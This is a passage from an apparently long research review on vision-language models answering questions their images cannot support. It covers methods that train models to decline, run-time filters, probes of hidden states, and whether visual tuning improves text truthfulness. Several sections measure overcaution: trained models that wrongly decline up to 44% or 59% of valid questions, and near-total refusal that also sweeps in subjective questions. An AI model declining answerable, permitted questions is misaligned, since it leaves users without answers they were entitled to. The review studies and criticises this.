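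The method made models wrongly decline some valid questions, and the share varied with the random seed. One run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mirage rate of 0.144 and wrongly declined 3.5% of valid questions. Another had a rate of 0.058 but wrongly declined 25.0%. The second run of InternVL3-8B reached 0.029, the lowest rate of all, by declining 44.3% of valid questions. Its accuracy on valid questions was 0.359, compared with 0.529 for the original model.

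The seeds seem to differ more in how readily the model declines to answer than in how well it recognises invalid images. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted this readiness after training by making the first token of a decline less probable. For one run, this lowered false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% on the development groups but raised the mirage rate from 0.060 to 0.103. When they used this adjustment to match two runs on false abstention, the difference between the runs' mirage rates shrank from 0.081 to at most 0.027.

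Training had smaller side effects in larger models. The original Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a mirage rate of 0.281, so scale alone had not solved the problem. Training lowered the rate to 0.101, with 4.6% false abstention and almost no change in accuracy, although there was only one run at that size.

### New domains and other benchmarks

A model could have learned what an invalid input looks like in each of the ten domains without learning anything general. To check, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the adapter, leaving out each domain in turn, and tested it on the missing domain. With three seeds per domain, the average mirage rate was 0.090, compared with 0.450 for the original model and 0.085 for the full method trained on every domain.

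The ability to recognise answerable questions transferred less well. The model wrongly declined 59% of valid pathology questions when pathology was left out of training, and 33% of the expert medical questions when those were left out. It apparently erred towards declining when the material was unfamiliar.

MMStar is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions selected because each one needs its image. Ahmed and colleagues made versions of 1,028 of these questions with blank and wrong images, using a different procedure from the one that produced the training data. Without further training, the trained model had a mirage rate of 0.052, compared with 0.380 for the original model. Its accuracy was 0.567, compared with 0.563 for the original, and false abstention rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%. This is the best evidence that the benefit extends beyond the team's own test, but the invalid inputs were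 still blank images and wrong images from the same or another category.

HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, charts and edited pictures, most of which can be answered from the picture. The training made no clear difference on it. The official score was 0.562 before training and 0.567 after, a change well within sampling error, while under a simpler scoring rule the score fell by 3.6 points, mainly on edited pictures. In *FINER*, preference training likewise brought no gain on visually difficult questions. Learning when to decline does not help a model that misreads a picture containing the answer.

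The benchmark also has 178 questions with no image. The original model declined none of them and the trained model declined 80, although its training included black images but no questions without an image. The official scoring counts these declines as correct.

### Recognising a mismatch without acting on it

The first stage of TIDE trains the connector to bring each question closer to its own image than to four alternatives, without any examples of declining to answer. A model trained only through this stage distinguished matching from mismatched images quite well. A valid pairing scored higher than a mismatch from another domain 97% of the time, and higher than a mismatch from the same domain 83% of the time.

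Yet the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the final test rose from 0.450 to 0.726 after this stage. The image vectors contained the information that the picture was wrong, but nothing in the training taught the model to use it to decline. When Ahmed and colleagues added a filter outside the model that blocked every input that scored below a cutoff, the mirage rates of the 15 runs fell to between 0.148 and 0.445.

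The size of the rise is doubtful because the contrast also damaged the model's output. Accuracy on valid images dropped from 0.490 to 0.364 in one run, and some replies were unreadable. The judge counted unreadable replies as mirages, but the human labellers did not. By the human labels, the mirage rate after this stage was 0.348, slightly below the original model's 0.394. It is safer to conclude that the contrast alone did not come close to removing mirages.

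A side experiment that trained the contrast from the theorem gives cleaner evidence of the same point, because the contrast works on the probability of the answer. Before training, the correct answer was more probable with the right image than with four wrong images for 75% of a sample of training questions. After training, this rose to 94%. The answers depended much more on the image, but the mirage rate barely changed.

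Grounding, meaning using the right picture well, is therefore a separate skill from restraint. The first hypothesis assumes that a model that looks for support in the image will decline to answer when it finds none, but in these experiments models had to be trained separately to decline.

The order of the stages also mattered. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, running the contrast stage after the decline training undid the declines on wrong images, with mirage rates of 0.509 to 0.576, but the model still declined blank ones. The adapter had learned to respond to image vectors that the contrast stage then changed. In five of the other runs, however, this order gave lower mirage rates than the standard order.

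### Withholding answers at run time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate check that blocks doubtful answers. Ahmed and colleagues tried eight published detectors on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of the best uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match. With a suitable cutoff, the detector gave a mirage rate of 0.060 and wrongly blocked 25.8% of valid questions. The full method's results were almost the same, at 0.060 and 29.2%.

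Training kept more correct answers than the filter did (45% of valid questions compared with 38%), because a filter can only discard the original model's answers. Training also did better on most other models. At equal rates of false abstention, the trained model had a clearly lower mirage rate in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the filter had a clearly lower rate in one.

The general matching model's strong results also show that much of the test can be passed by checking whether the picture fits the subject of the question. That check would not catch the question about the dogs' names, because a photograph of two dogs fits a question about two dogs very well.

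Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate filter on the same principle in *Detect Before You Leap*. It uses CLIP, which processes a picture's patches through a series of layers. At each layer, the filter measures how closely the ten most relevant patches match the question. The match should strengthen towards the later layers for a valid picture, as the relevant details emerge, and stay flatter for an unrelated one. A fixed formula combines this trend with CLIP's overall match between picture and question into a score, and the filter blocks low-scoring inputs before the vision-language model starts to answer.

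They tested 14 models on the same ten domains and four kinds of input. Their mirage rate is a share of all inputs, three quarters of which were invalid, so multiplying it by 4/3 gives the rate for invalid inputs alone. By that measure, the models produced mirages on 76% to 100% of invalid inputs. The filter alone let through 10%, and a version that also used the model's own assessment of the image let through 8% to 10%.

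Miah and colleagues report how often the filter classified inputs correctly, but not how often it blocked valid ones. Their figures imply that the best version blocked at most about a fifth of valid inputs. These rates count inputs that the filter allowed, whereas Ahmed and colleagues judged written replies and did not include this filter in their comparison.

A third approach uses classifiers to examine the model's internal state while it answers, as in Ben-Levi and colleagues' *Mirage Probes*. For questions about radiology images, a simple classifier correctly identified whether a single reply was mirage-like 72% to 75% of the time. A classifier that compared matched replies to two wordings of the same question was right at least 96% of the time, but a deployed system would not normally have such a pair. The image encoder and the connector carried no detectable signal.

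When Ahmed and colleagues ran the released code as a filter, the mirage rate was 0.131, compared with 0.064 for their adapter. The filter also kept fewer correct answers than the adapter. These figures come from the judge that reads only the reply.

Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that removing guessable questions from the training data would not stop mirages in which the model forms a false internal picture. They say stopping those will require changing the model's representations, but they did not test such a change. In the adapter experiments, training on examples with blank and wrong images removed most mirages while the encoder and connector stayed fixed. This only partly tests their claim, because the experiments measured only the model's replies. The model may have stopped forming false pictures, or it may still form them and have learned to decline anyway.

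## Training models to decline questions the image cannot answer

The question about the dogs' names comes with the right picture, so the model has to detect that one fact is missing from it. Models trained directly on such questions decline far more often afterwards, but it is harder to show that they decline because the fact is missing.

### Four kinds of unanswerable question

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 questions, all classed as unanswerable, about 2,334 pictures. The questions fall into four types, which the table illustrates with a picture of elephants by the water. The last column gives the reply that seems most useful to the person asking.

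| Type | Example | Number | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | Why have the elephants gathered here? | 3,122 | The picture does not show the reason |
| False premise | A question that assumes a blizzard on a snowy tundra | 2,623 | There is no snow in the picture |
| Subjective or philosophical | Does the scene evoke the interconnectedness of living beings? | 3,983 | An opinion, given as one |
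| Vague | A question about "the thing" | 2,430 | Which thing do you mean? |

Only the context-dependent questions, about a quarter of the total, closely resemble the one about the dogs' names. A caption or a second photograph could explain why the elephants gathered, but no further evidence would settle whether the scene evokes interconnectedness. Declining the first question requires detecting that a fact is missing, while declining the second follows a policy about opinions that not every user would want. Zhu and colleagues also count correcting a false premise as a refusal, although the picture supports the answer "There is no snow", so a single refusal rate combines several skills.

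Zhu and colleagues had four vision-language models write nearly 800,000 candidate questions. They kept only those that at least three of five strong models tried to answer, and used OpenAI's o1 to remove questions that did not fit their type. The researchers then rated a sample of 100 questions on whether they were unanswerable and fitted their type. The average rating was 2.63 out of 3, so some of the questions are probably flawed.

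The 28 models tested refused 21.3% of the questions on average. This figure is low partly because the questions chosen were ones that strong models tend to answer, so it does not estimate how often models refuse unanswerable questions in general. The rates ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B, two models of similar size. Llama-3.2-90B also gave the least reasonable explanations for its refusals and the least helpful replies, so its high refusal rate is weak evidence that it recognizes unanswerable questions better. Most models refused fewer than 5% of the subjective questions.

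To test whether refusals depend on picture quality, Zhu and colleagues degraded 250 of the pictures and gave them to five models with the same questions. Random noise generally made the models refuse less often, and lower contrast had mixed effects. A model that looked for support in the picture should have refused more often as the picture got worse. Ahmed and colleagues' model refused more often when they blurred its images, but only after it had been trained on blank and wrong images.

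### Near-total refusal after training

Zhu and colleagues then trained three open models on 5,000 unanswerable questions paired with good refusals and 5,000 examples from RLHF-V, the set of human-corrected replies. They added the RLHF-V examples to prevent excessive refusal. On 1,320 new unanswerable questions, ordinary supervised tuning raised the refusal rate from 28.9% to 98.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 13.1% to 95.7% for InternVL2.5-8B and from 14.3% to 98.7% for InternVL2.5-2B. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images, fell by 0.9 to 1.8 points.

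A second experiment shows that refusal rate alone is not enough to judge a model. The team trained models only on COCO photographs and tested them on HaloQuest images, some of them computer-generated. After preference training with DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 99.9% of the unanswerable questions, but its MMMU accuracy fell from 50.9% to 17.0%. With SimPO, a preference method that doesn't use DPO's frozen reference copy of the model, the same model refused 98.5% and lost no accuracy on MMMU.

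Suresh and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 training examples. They tested the models on 900 MoHoBench questions about 176 pictures, none of which appeared in training. Besides supervised tuning, DPO and SimPO, they used ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised tuning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused when given no instruction about refusing. The figures in brackets show the percentage of replies that combined refusal language with an attempted answer.

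| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 (1.8) | 26.6 (1.6) | 34.7 (2.4) |
| Supervised | 87.7 (27.9) | 90.3 (17.1) | 94.9 (17.7) |
| ORPO | 83.9 (33.2) | 87.3 (13.4) | 94.2 (22.3) |
| DPO | 40.4 (2.1) | 31.1 (1.0) | 88.7 (24.1) |
| SimPO | 20.0 (2.8) | 27.7 (1.7) | 38.9 (2.6) |

The two methods that train directly on the words of a refusal had large effects on every model, while DPO had a large effect only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Supervised tuning with an added instruction to refuse when evidence is insufficient brought refusal rates to between 98.3% and 99.9%, and the share of mixed replies reached 30.8% in InternVL3-2B.

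Even without the mixed replies, which decline a question and then answer it anyway, supervised tuning raised refusal by 64 to 72 points. But near-total refusal does not mean that the models almost always withheld unsupported answers. A reply can say the picture does not show why the elephants gathered and still claim that they came to drink.

Sometimes the best reply may combine an answer with a refusal. If someone asks for the larger dog's colour and name, the best reply is that the dog is brown and that the picture does not give its name. MoHoBench questions are meant to be unanswerable as a whole, but a model can still report something relevant that is visible. A useful score for partly answerable requests would grade each part separately, giving credit for the colour and for not guessing the name. A single label for the whole reply cannot distinguish this from a refusal followed by a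 guess.

The stated reasons for refusing also changed. Before training, InternVL3-2B gave no clear reason in more than a third of its refusals. After supervised tuning, the judge classed every refusal as based on missing evidence. Because the training targets were refusals with explanations, the model could have learned to reproduce the explanations without getting better at recognizing when evidence is missing.

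### A control that is too easy

None of the 12 trained models refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in a picture, and their MMMU accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points. But a model that had learned to refuse every "why" question and every question about feelings would also refuse none of these requests. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no answerable questions matched to the unanswerable ones.

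A harder control would ask the same question, "What is the larger dog's name?", about two pictures. In one, the larger dog's tag is legible and reads "Max". In the other, the dog has turned and the tag is out of sight. The model cannot tell from the question's wording whether to answer. It should get credit only if it answers for the first picture and declines for the second. This applies the principle of Miyai and colleagues' dual accuracy to two pictures that both fit the question.

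Pairing solvable and unsolvable questions is not enough if the two versions differ in some other obvious way. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, looked for such differences in Miyai and colleagues' *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, which has three sets of multiple-choice questions. In the unsolvable versions, the first set lacks the right option, the second has options that do not fit the question, and the third has a picture that does not fit the question. He and Chen trained small classifiers to separate solvable from unsolvable versions using either the text or the picture. Classifiers using only the text reached 99.8% accuracy on the first set and 98.1% on the second. On the third set, the text was useless, but classifiers using only the picture reached 74.7%.

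Models that never trained on the benchmark had no chance to learn the giveaways, so these figures do not invalidate their scores. But if the unsolvable examples used in training share a recognisable style, a model can lower its loss as much by refusing that style as by checking the evidence. He and Chen did not audit MoHoBench, which has no answerable questions for comparison, but its training mixture has an obvious weakness of this kind because the questions to refuse came from one procedure and the examples to answer came from a separate collection.

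### What instructions and steering change

Adding an instruction can raise refusal without any training, as the vague instruction to refuse what "should not be answered" did in InternVL3-2B. The instruction's position also affects refusal. Suresh and colleagues placed their instruction about insufficient evidence either before or after the question, keeping the picture, the question and the instruction's meaning the same. Moving the instruction after the question lowered refusal by 7.6 points in InternVL3-2B and 8.1 in InternVL3-8B, but raised it by 14.9 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

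Moving the instruction changed whether the model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of the questions, depending on the instruction and model. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the averages hide much of the instability. If a refusal depended mainly on whether the fact was in the picture, few questions should have switched.

The instruction also greatly increased refusals of questions where missing visual evidence is not the main problem. When placed after the question, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 6% to 68% on subjective questions and from 57% to 91% on context-dependent ones. The instruction was to refuse if the answer was uncertain or the evidence was lacking, so the model was following it when it refused subjective questions. But a developer who wanted a model to admit missing facts would also have made it refuse many subjective questions, such as whether a scene looks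 peaceful.

Suresh and colleagues next changed the model's internal state directly. As a model processes its input, each layer passes a vector called a hidden state to the next. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of the input, h, for 5,000 unanswerable questions, some of which the original model had refused. They averaged it separately over the refused and the answered questions, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction v. They then added a fixed amount of this direction while the model processed new questions and wrote its replies:

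v = mean(h for refused questions) − mean(h for answered questions)

h′ = h + α·v/‖v‖

Because v is divided by its length, α alone sets the size of the push. It was 6 or 8, depending on the model. With no instruction, the push raised refusal by 8.0 points in InternVL3-2B, 4.4 in InternVL3-8B and 5.2 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Refusal rose in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. Neither random directions of the same size nor directions computed from shuffled labels had this effect. The models still refused none of 704 requests to describe pictures, and MMMU accuracy changed by less than half a point.

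Without an instruction, refusals rose mostly where they should, by 8 to 14 points on context-dependent questions and only 2 to 3 points on subjective ones. With the evidence instruction, however, refusals of subjective questions rose by as much as 18 points. The direction also may not separate missing evidence from available evidence, because the team built it from 5,000 questions that were all supposed to be unanswerable, and it separates the ones the model refused from the ones it answered.

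### Models that register missing evidence but answer anyway

To look for a direction of the second kind, He and Chen first needed answerable and unanswerable questions that were hard to tell apart by their wording. They had a large model, Qwen3.5-122B, write questions about detailed natural photographs. They then trained a classifier to predict answerability from the text alone and kept roughly the third of the questions on which it did worst. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions against the pictures and passed only 926. They added an equal number of answerable questions to make the 1,852-question benchmark VAD-R.

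Most unanswerable questions are about ordinary visual facts. The detail is too small or blurred in 52% of them and hidden from view in 44%, and some questions fall in both groups. On the 300 test questions, classifiers given only the text or only the picture did no better than chance. A human expert checked the annotations for 100 test questions and confirmed 93.

He and Chen tested 11 models in two ways. In the direct test, a model received only the picture and the question. In the judgement test, it had to answer yes or no to "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The table shows the percentage of each kind of question that the models recognised.

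| Models | Direct: answered answerable questions | Direct: declined unanswerable questions | Judgement: "yes" to answerable questions | Judgement: "no" to unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 open models | 100.0 | 11.4 | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Average of 3 closed models | 98.0 | 16.3 | 68.4 | 94.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7 | 14.6 | 38.4 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 11.9 | 90.1 | 89.4 |

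Part of the difference between the tests arises because models are more inclined to say no in the judgement test. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified nearly every unanswerable question in that test, but it also rejected more than 60% of the answerable ones. This tendency cannot explain the result for GPT-5.4 mini, which judged both kinds of question correctly about 90% of the time but declined only 12% of the unanswerable ones when asked them directly. It could evidently judge whether a question was answerable, but unless asked to, it either did not do so or did not act on its judgement.

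To find out which, He and Chen measured what the hidden states contained before two open models began to reply. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states of answerable and of unanswerable training questions. The difference between the averages gives an answerability direction, d. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

z = (h − c)·d/σ

Here c is the midpoint between the two averages, d has length 1, and σ is the spread of the training scores. A positive score means the hidden state lies on the answerable side.

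He and Chen tested whether answerable questions get higher scores than unanswerable ones. Guessing would correctly rank a random pair, one of each kind, half the time. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scores from the judgement test ranked such pairs correctly 92% of the time at one late layer. He and Chen then applied the direction from the judgement test to hidden states from the direct test, in which nobody had asked the model about answerability. The ranking was still correct 90% of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 95% and 94%.

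The hidden states therefore carry information about missing evidence even when the model is about to answer. The scores that the model assigns to every possible first token also carry this information. An earlier method, LVLM-LP, trains a simple classifier on those scores, and the classifier was right on 81% of the VAD-R test questions for the 3B model and 87% for the 7B.

He and Chen call this a disconnect between representation and action. The finding matches the result of Ahmed and colleagues' contrast training, but these models had no extra training and were shown the right picture.

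The measurement has limits. A classifier trained on answerability labels can find information that the model never uses. The benchmark may also make the Qwen models look better than they are, because it kept an unanswerable question only if another Qwen model was confident that it was unanswerable. He and Chen attribute the disconnect to training that mostly rewards answers, which fits the composition of LLaVA's data. But they did not compare models trained on data with different shares of declines.

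### Training the decision separately

Rep2Act, He and Chen's remedy, trains the model to start with a decision, the token A for "answerable" or U for "unanswerable", and then give an explanation and the reply. The training data consist of 1,226 VAD-R questions, 1,703 answerable questions from the science exam set ScienceQA and 1,703 unanswerable ones from VizWiz, the set of questions from visually impaired people.

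Besides the ordinary loss, they used three others. One trains a small classifier on the late hidden states to predict A or U. Another asks the model to prefer the right token by a clear margin:

L_margin = max(0, γ − s(v_A − v_U))

The v's are the model's scores for the two tokens, s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and γ is 1. If the model scores U only 0.4 higher than A on the question about the dogs' names, the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero once U leads by 1. The third loss discourages replies that contradict the decision by making the correct explanation and reply more probable after the right token than after the wrong one. With the margin loss but not the third, 11% of replies contradicted the model's decision. Adding the third loss reduced this to less than 1%.

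When replying, the trained model bases its decision on a weighted average of the classifier's probability and its own. The table compares Rep2Act with ordinary supervised tuning of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on different kinds of target replies. The figures are percentages of VAD-R test questions.

| Training targets | Answered answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 13.3 |
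| Short replies | 98.0 | 28.0 |
| Short replies after reasoning | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| Detailed replies | 92.0 | 63.3 |
| Detailed replies after reasoning | 88.0 | 65.3 |
| Rep2Act | 86.7 | 86.0 |

Training on short replies, such as "I cannot answer", had little effect, whereas supervised tuning in MoHoBench produced refusal rates around 90% or higher. The most likely explanation is that VAD-R's answerable questions look like its unanswerable ones, so a model cannot do well by learning which style of question to refuse. Training on replies that explain what is missing worked much better, perhaps because the model has to attend to the relevant part of the picture to predict them.

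Rep2Act's improvement also reflects more than a greater readiness to decline. A model that declined at random would get as many answerable questions newly wrong as unanswerable ones newly right. Rep2Act gained 73 points on unanswerable questions and lost 13 on answerable ones, raising overall accuracy from 56.7% to 86.3%. The 7B version's overall accuracy rose from 59.3% to 88.7%.

The same 3B model's accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points on three easier controls, POPE and two other sets of ordinary answerable questions. A developer who checked only those would have missed the 13-point drop and concluded that the training caused almost no false abstention.

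A model can also decline when it should without being able to say which evidence is missing. He and Chen used LVLM-LP's classifier to decide when the 3B model should decline, and had the model complete a sentence explaining why. The decision to answer or decline was right for 81% of the questions. But only 26% of the responses gave a correct answer or a correct account of what was missing, compared with 30% for the original model.

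### Facts missing from the picture and facts missing from the model

The photograph of the dogs does not contain their names, so no viewer could give them. It might show the larger dog clearly enough for a breeder to identify its breed. A model that cannot recognise breeds should decline that question too, but it should say that it does not know the breed rather than wrongly claim that the picture does not show enough.

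MoHoBench does not clearly separate the two cases. Zhu and colleagues describe honesty as a model's ability to recognise and communicate the limits of its own knowledge. But they label a question unanswerable if the link between the picture and the information needed is unreliable. That depends on the question and the picture, so the label is the same for all 28 models. A model could therefore score perfectly on MoHoBench and still confidently name the wrong breed.

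In VAD-R, whether a question can be answered depends partly on the model. More than half of the unanswerable questions concern details that are too small or blurred, and a better image encoder might make out some that a worse one cannot. Only 16 of the 926 need outside information, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can judge what is visible and hardly tests whether it can judge the limits of its knowledge.

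A fixed set of labels may include confident answers about details that a weaker model cannot make out. Training on those answers could teach the model to guess, as Kang and colleagues' models did on unfamiliar questions. To avoid this, a developer would have to test each model first, then train it to say that it does not know the answer to questions it reliably gets wrong.

Two changes to the input would distinguish declines due to missing evidence from declines due to missing knowledge. If the model declined to give a name because the image didn't show it, the model should answer when given a photograph with a legible name tag. A written guide to dog breeds should let it answer a breed question it had declined for lack of knowledge, but should make no difference to the question about the name. If both kinds of decline responded equally to either change, the model would have learned to be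 cautious about difficult questions in general.

### Recognising missing evidence beyond the training questions

He and Chen also tested Rep2Act on two benchmarks from other teams, where the gains were much smaller. The 3B model's accuracy, scored on whether it correctly answered or declined, rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. He and Chen describe this as effective generalisation, but the trained model was right only slightly more than half the time on both benchmarks.

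TUBench's official prompts, which state that a question may be unanswerable, gave a larger improvement, from 59.2% to 64.9%. Most of the gain came from questions about tables, one of the four subsets, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 71.8%. However, the unanswerable tables have blanked-out cells, and a classifier could identify them from the image alone 99.7% of the time. Accuracy also rose by 4 points on computer code and 6 on geometry, but it fell from 71.4% to 68.2% on general visual questions, the subset closest to the training material.

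The strongest evidence that trained models recognise unanswerable questions is Rep2Act's performance on VAD-R, where neither the wording nor the image alone reveals whether a question can be answered. Even there, much of this ability existed before training, since the original model's hidden states already separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Training mainly taught the model to act on that information for questions like those it was trained on. The MoHoBench results are consistent with the same change, but also with models learning to refuse a certain style of question. The mixed replies suggest that at least some of the refusals are stock phrases that don't reflect recognition.

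## Tests of text-only behaviour after visual training

If image-anchored data teach a general habit of consulting the evidence, models should still show that habit when they answer from a written passage or from memory, without a picture. The strongest claim of this kind comes from an early study of small models, *Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which reported that visual instruction tuning makes language models more truthful on ordinary text questions.

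### Training with pictures, testing without them

Tu and colleagues started from six language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Three (OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B) had only learned to continue text. The other three (OpenAlpaca-3B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA2-chat-7B) were versions of these also tuned to follow instructions.

The researchers followed LLaVA's two-stage recipe. In the second stage, they trained on 80,000 of LLaVA's examples using either full tuning, which updates every weight of the language model, or LoRA, which freezes those weights and trains a small adapter. They then discarded the image encoder and the connector and tested the language model alone. The table shows scores in percent on TruthfulQA-mc2, one of their two multiple-choice tests of truthfulness.

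| Starting model | Before | After full tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 34.6 | 32.9 | 35.6 |
| OpenAlpaca-3B | 34.2 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.1 | 35.8 | not reported |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.0 | 35.8 | not reported |
| LLaMA2-7B | 38.9 | 40.2 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | 44.6 | 41.0 | 44.6 |

LLaMA2 gained 7.1 points with LoRA, which put it slightly above LLaMA2-chat, a model Meta had tuned with more than a million human annotations. But Vicuna's score fell by 11.2 points after full tuning. Of the ten tuned models, five improved, three got worse and two stayed the same, and the average change was close to zero. Scores rose by 3 points on average with LoRA and fell by about 2 with full tuning.

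Tu and colleagues acknowledge that visual tuning does little for models that already follow instructions. Vicuna is LLaMA-7B with further training on 125,000 conversations, and its drop seems to come from losing whatever truthfulness those conversations had added. After full visual tuning, the two models had the same score on one version of the test and were within 0.2 points of each other on the other two.

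### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A typical question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model that has absorbed popular belief will favour "you get arthritis" over "nothing much happens".

In the mc2 version, the model does not write a reply. The test takes a list of true and false answers and measures how much of the model's probability falls on the true ones:

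mc2 score = probability of the true answers / probability of all listed answers

If the true answers to the knuckle question have a total probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.07, the score is 0.03/0.10 = 30%. The final score is the average over all questions.

This is a different skill from evidential restraint. The test supplies no evidence, so a good score depends on prior knowledge, which a restrained model should set aside when it answers from a picture or a passage. The two skills can conflict. If a user supplies an article that blames arthritis on knuckle-cracking and asks what cause the article gives, the restrained reply is to report the misconception. The model also only assigns probabilities to answers that other people wrote, so it has no chance to say that it cannot tell.

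### The same text without the pictures

Tu and colleagues also trained models on LLaVA's questions and answers without the images, and these models did about as well as the ones trained with images. Including the images added 2.5 points on average across three of the tests, one of which measures moral judgement rather than truthfulness. They stress that this gain was consistent across models, but attribute most of the overall improvement to the quality of the text.

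The result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a general habit. A model trained to answer "a black SUV" to a question about a picture it never received is learning to answer without evidence, so this training should have lowered the TruthfulQA score if the test measured restraint. GPT-4 wrote the target answers, so the small models may have picked up some of its way of answering, which would not require pictures.

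In runs with 20,000 examples each, training on detailed descriptions or reasoning examples tended to raise TruthfulQA scores more than training on conversations did. Of the three types, descriptions stay closest to the picture and reasoning examples go furthest beyond it, so one would expect reasoning examples to help least if the gain came from learning to check claims against the picture.

Another result in the paper supports the same conclusion, though Tu and colleagues do not draw it. They tested six of the tuned models on POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is in a picture. LLaMA2 with LoRA, the model with the largest TruthfulQA gain, scored between 50.4% and 50.8% on POPE's three sets, which is about chance. The model could write captions of some quality, so it did receive information from the image, but it had not learned to check whether an object was there. A learned habit of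 checking images is therefore an unlikely cause of its gain in truthfulness.

Vicuna had the largest loss on TruthfulQA and by far the best POPE scores, from 66.5% to 76.5%. Across the six models, those that did better on POPE generally gained less or lost more on TruthfulQA. With so few models, this pattern may only reflect their starting points, because the instruction-tuned ones had more truthfulness to lose and were better at following POPE's question format.

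### Answering from a supplied passage

Two of the paper's other tests come closer to measuring whether a model answers only from the evidence given. SQuAD tests whether it can find facts stated in a passage, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage. The table shows scores on both before and after visual tuning, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

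| Starting model and tuning | SQuAD (F1) | BoolQ (accuracy) | MMLU (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, full | 19.5 → 9.1 | 75.1 → 47.5 | 36.8 → 27.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, full | 19.3 → 10.1 | 78.1 → 52.5 | 47.2 → 44.0 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, full | 20.7 → 8.6 | 65.6 → 53.6 | 26.7 → 26.5 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, LoRA | 20.7 → 18.8 | 65.6 → 66.3 | 26.7 → 26.8 |
| OpenAlpaca-3B, full | 28.2 → 12.1 | 71.1 → 69.0 | 24.9 → 24.5 |
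| OpenAlpaca-3B, LoRA | 28.2 → 24.2 | 71.1 → 71.1 | 24.9 → 24.3 |

Full tuning cut each model's SQuAD score roughly in half, a drop of 9 to 16 points. A habit of consulting the supplied evidence should have raised the scores. There are at least two other explanations for the drop, and both are inferences from the table.

The first possible explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. This fits LLaMA-7B's results well: its MMLU score fell most of the way to chance level, and its score on school maths problems fell from 8.0% to 0.9%.

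The other explanation is answer format. SQuAD's F1 measures word overlap between the reply and a short reference answer, ignoring articles. Suppose the reference is "brown" and the model replies "The larger dog was brown". One of the four counted words matches, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 40%, although the answer is right. A correct reply with 20 counted words would score under 10%. LLaVA's targets are mostly full sentences, so a model trained on them could lose this many points without getting worse at reading comprehension.

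OpenAlpaca-3B's results fit the format explanation best. It had the largest drop on SQuAD but lost only 2 points on BoolQ, where a one-word answer is enough. For LLaMA and Vicuna, long replies probably don't fully explain the decline, because their BoolQ accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing.

A change of format could also hide a real improvement, so these scores do not prove that visual tuning left restraint unchanged. The later of SQuAD's two versions includes questions that the passage does not answer. Tu and colleagues do not state which version they used or give separate results for unanswerable questions, which would have been the most relevant results.

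### Later evidence on truthfulness and forgetting

The journal version of *Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller gain from visual tuning with newer models, averaging 0.6% for the LLaMA3 series. It also reports that GPT-4V-turbo, which accepts images, beat the text-only GPT-4-turbo by about 1.6%. This second comparison is weak evidence about visual training, since OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

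*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of grounding. It concentrates training on the examples and words for which the image adds the most information. This improved visual grounding but barely changed TruthfulQA scores, which went from 45.9% to 46.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 46.5% to 46.4% for ShareGPT4V-7B, a similar model. Making a model rely more on its images apparently doesn't make it more resistant to misconceptions.

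Other work has mostly looked at forgetting. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, found that visual instruction tuning still causes significant losses on language benchmarks, even in models as strong as Llama3. They recovered much of the lost ability by keeping the large weight changes from visual tuning and suppressing the many small ones. They also report that this reduced "context hallucination" in the model's writing. If undoing part of the visual tuning makes a model invent less, the tuning probably did not teach it to avoid inventing things.

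However, forgetting is not always permanent. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), models trained on a counting task began answering caption requests with counts, such as "There is 1 pillows in this image." They resumed writing captions after further training on more varied questions about pathology images. This supports the format explanation for the SQuAD scores, although the experiment used images rather than passages.

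The effect of visual training on text also depends on the skill. In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), reinforcement learning on images and text lowered scores on text-only maths but raised them on tests of general knowledge. *See the Text* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on instructions shown as images of text, and the model improved more on five ordinary text benchmarks than a version trained on plain text did. So learning can transfer from image input to text input, at least when the image contains the same kind of material as the text.

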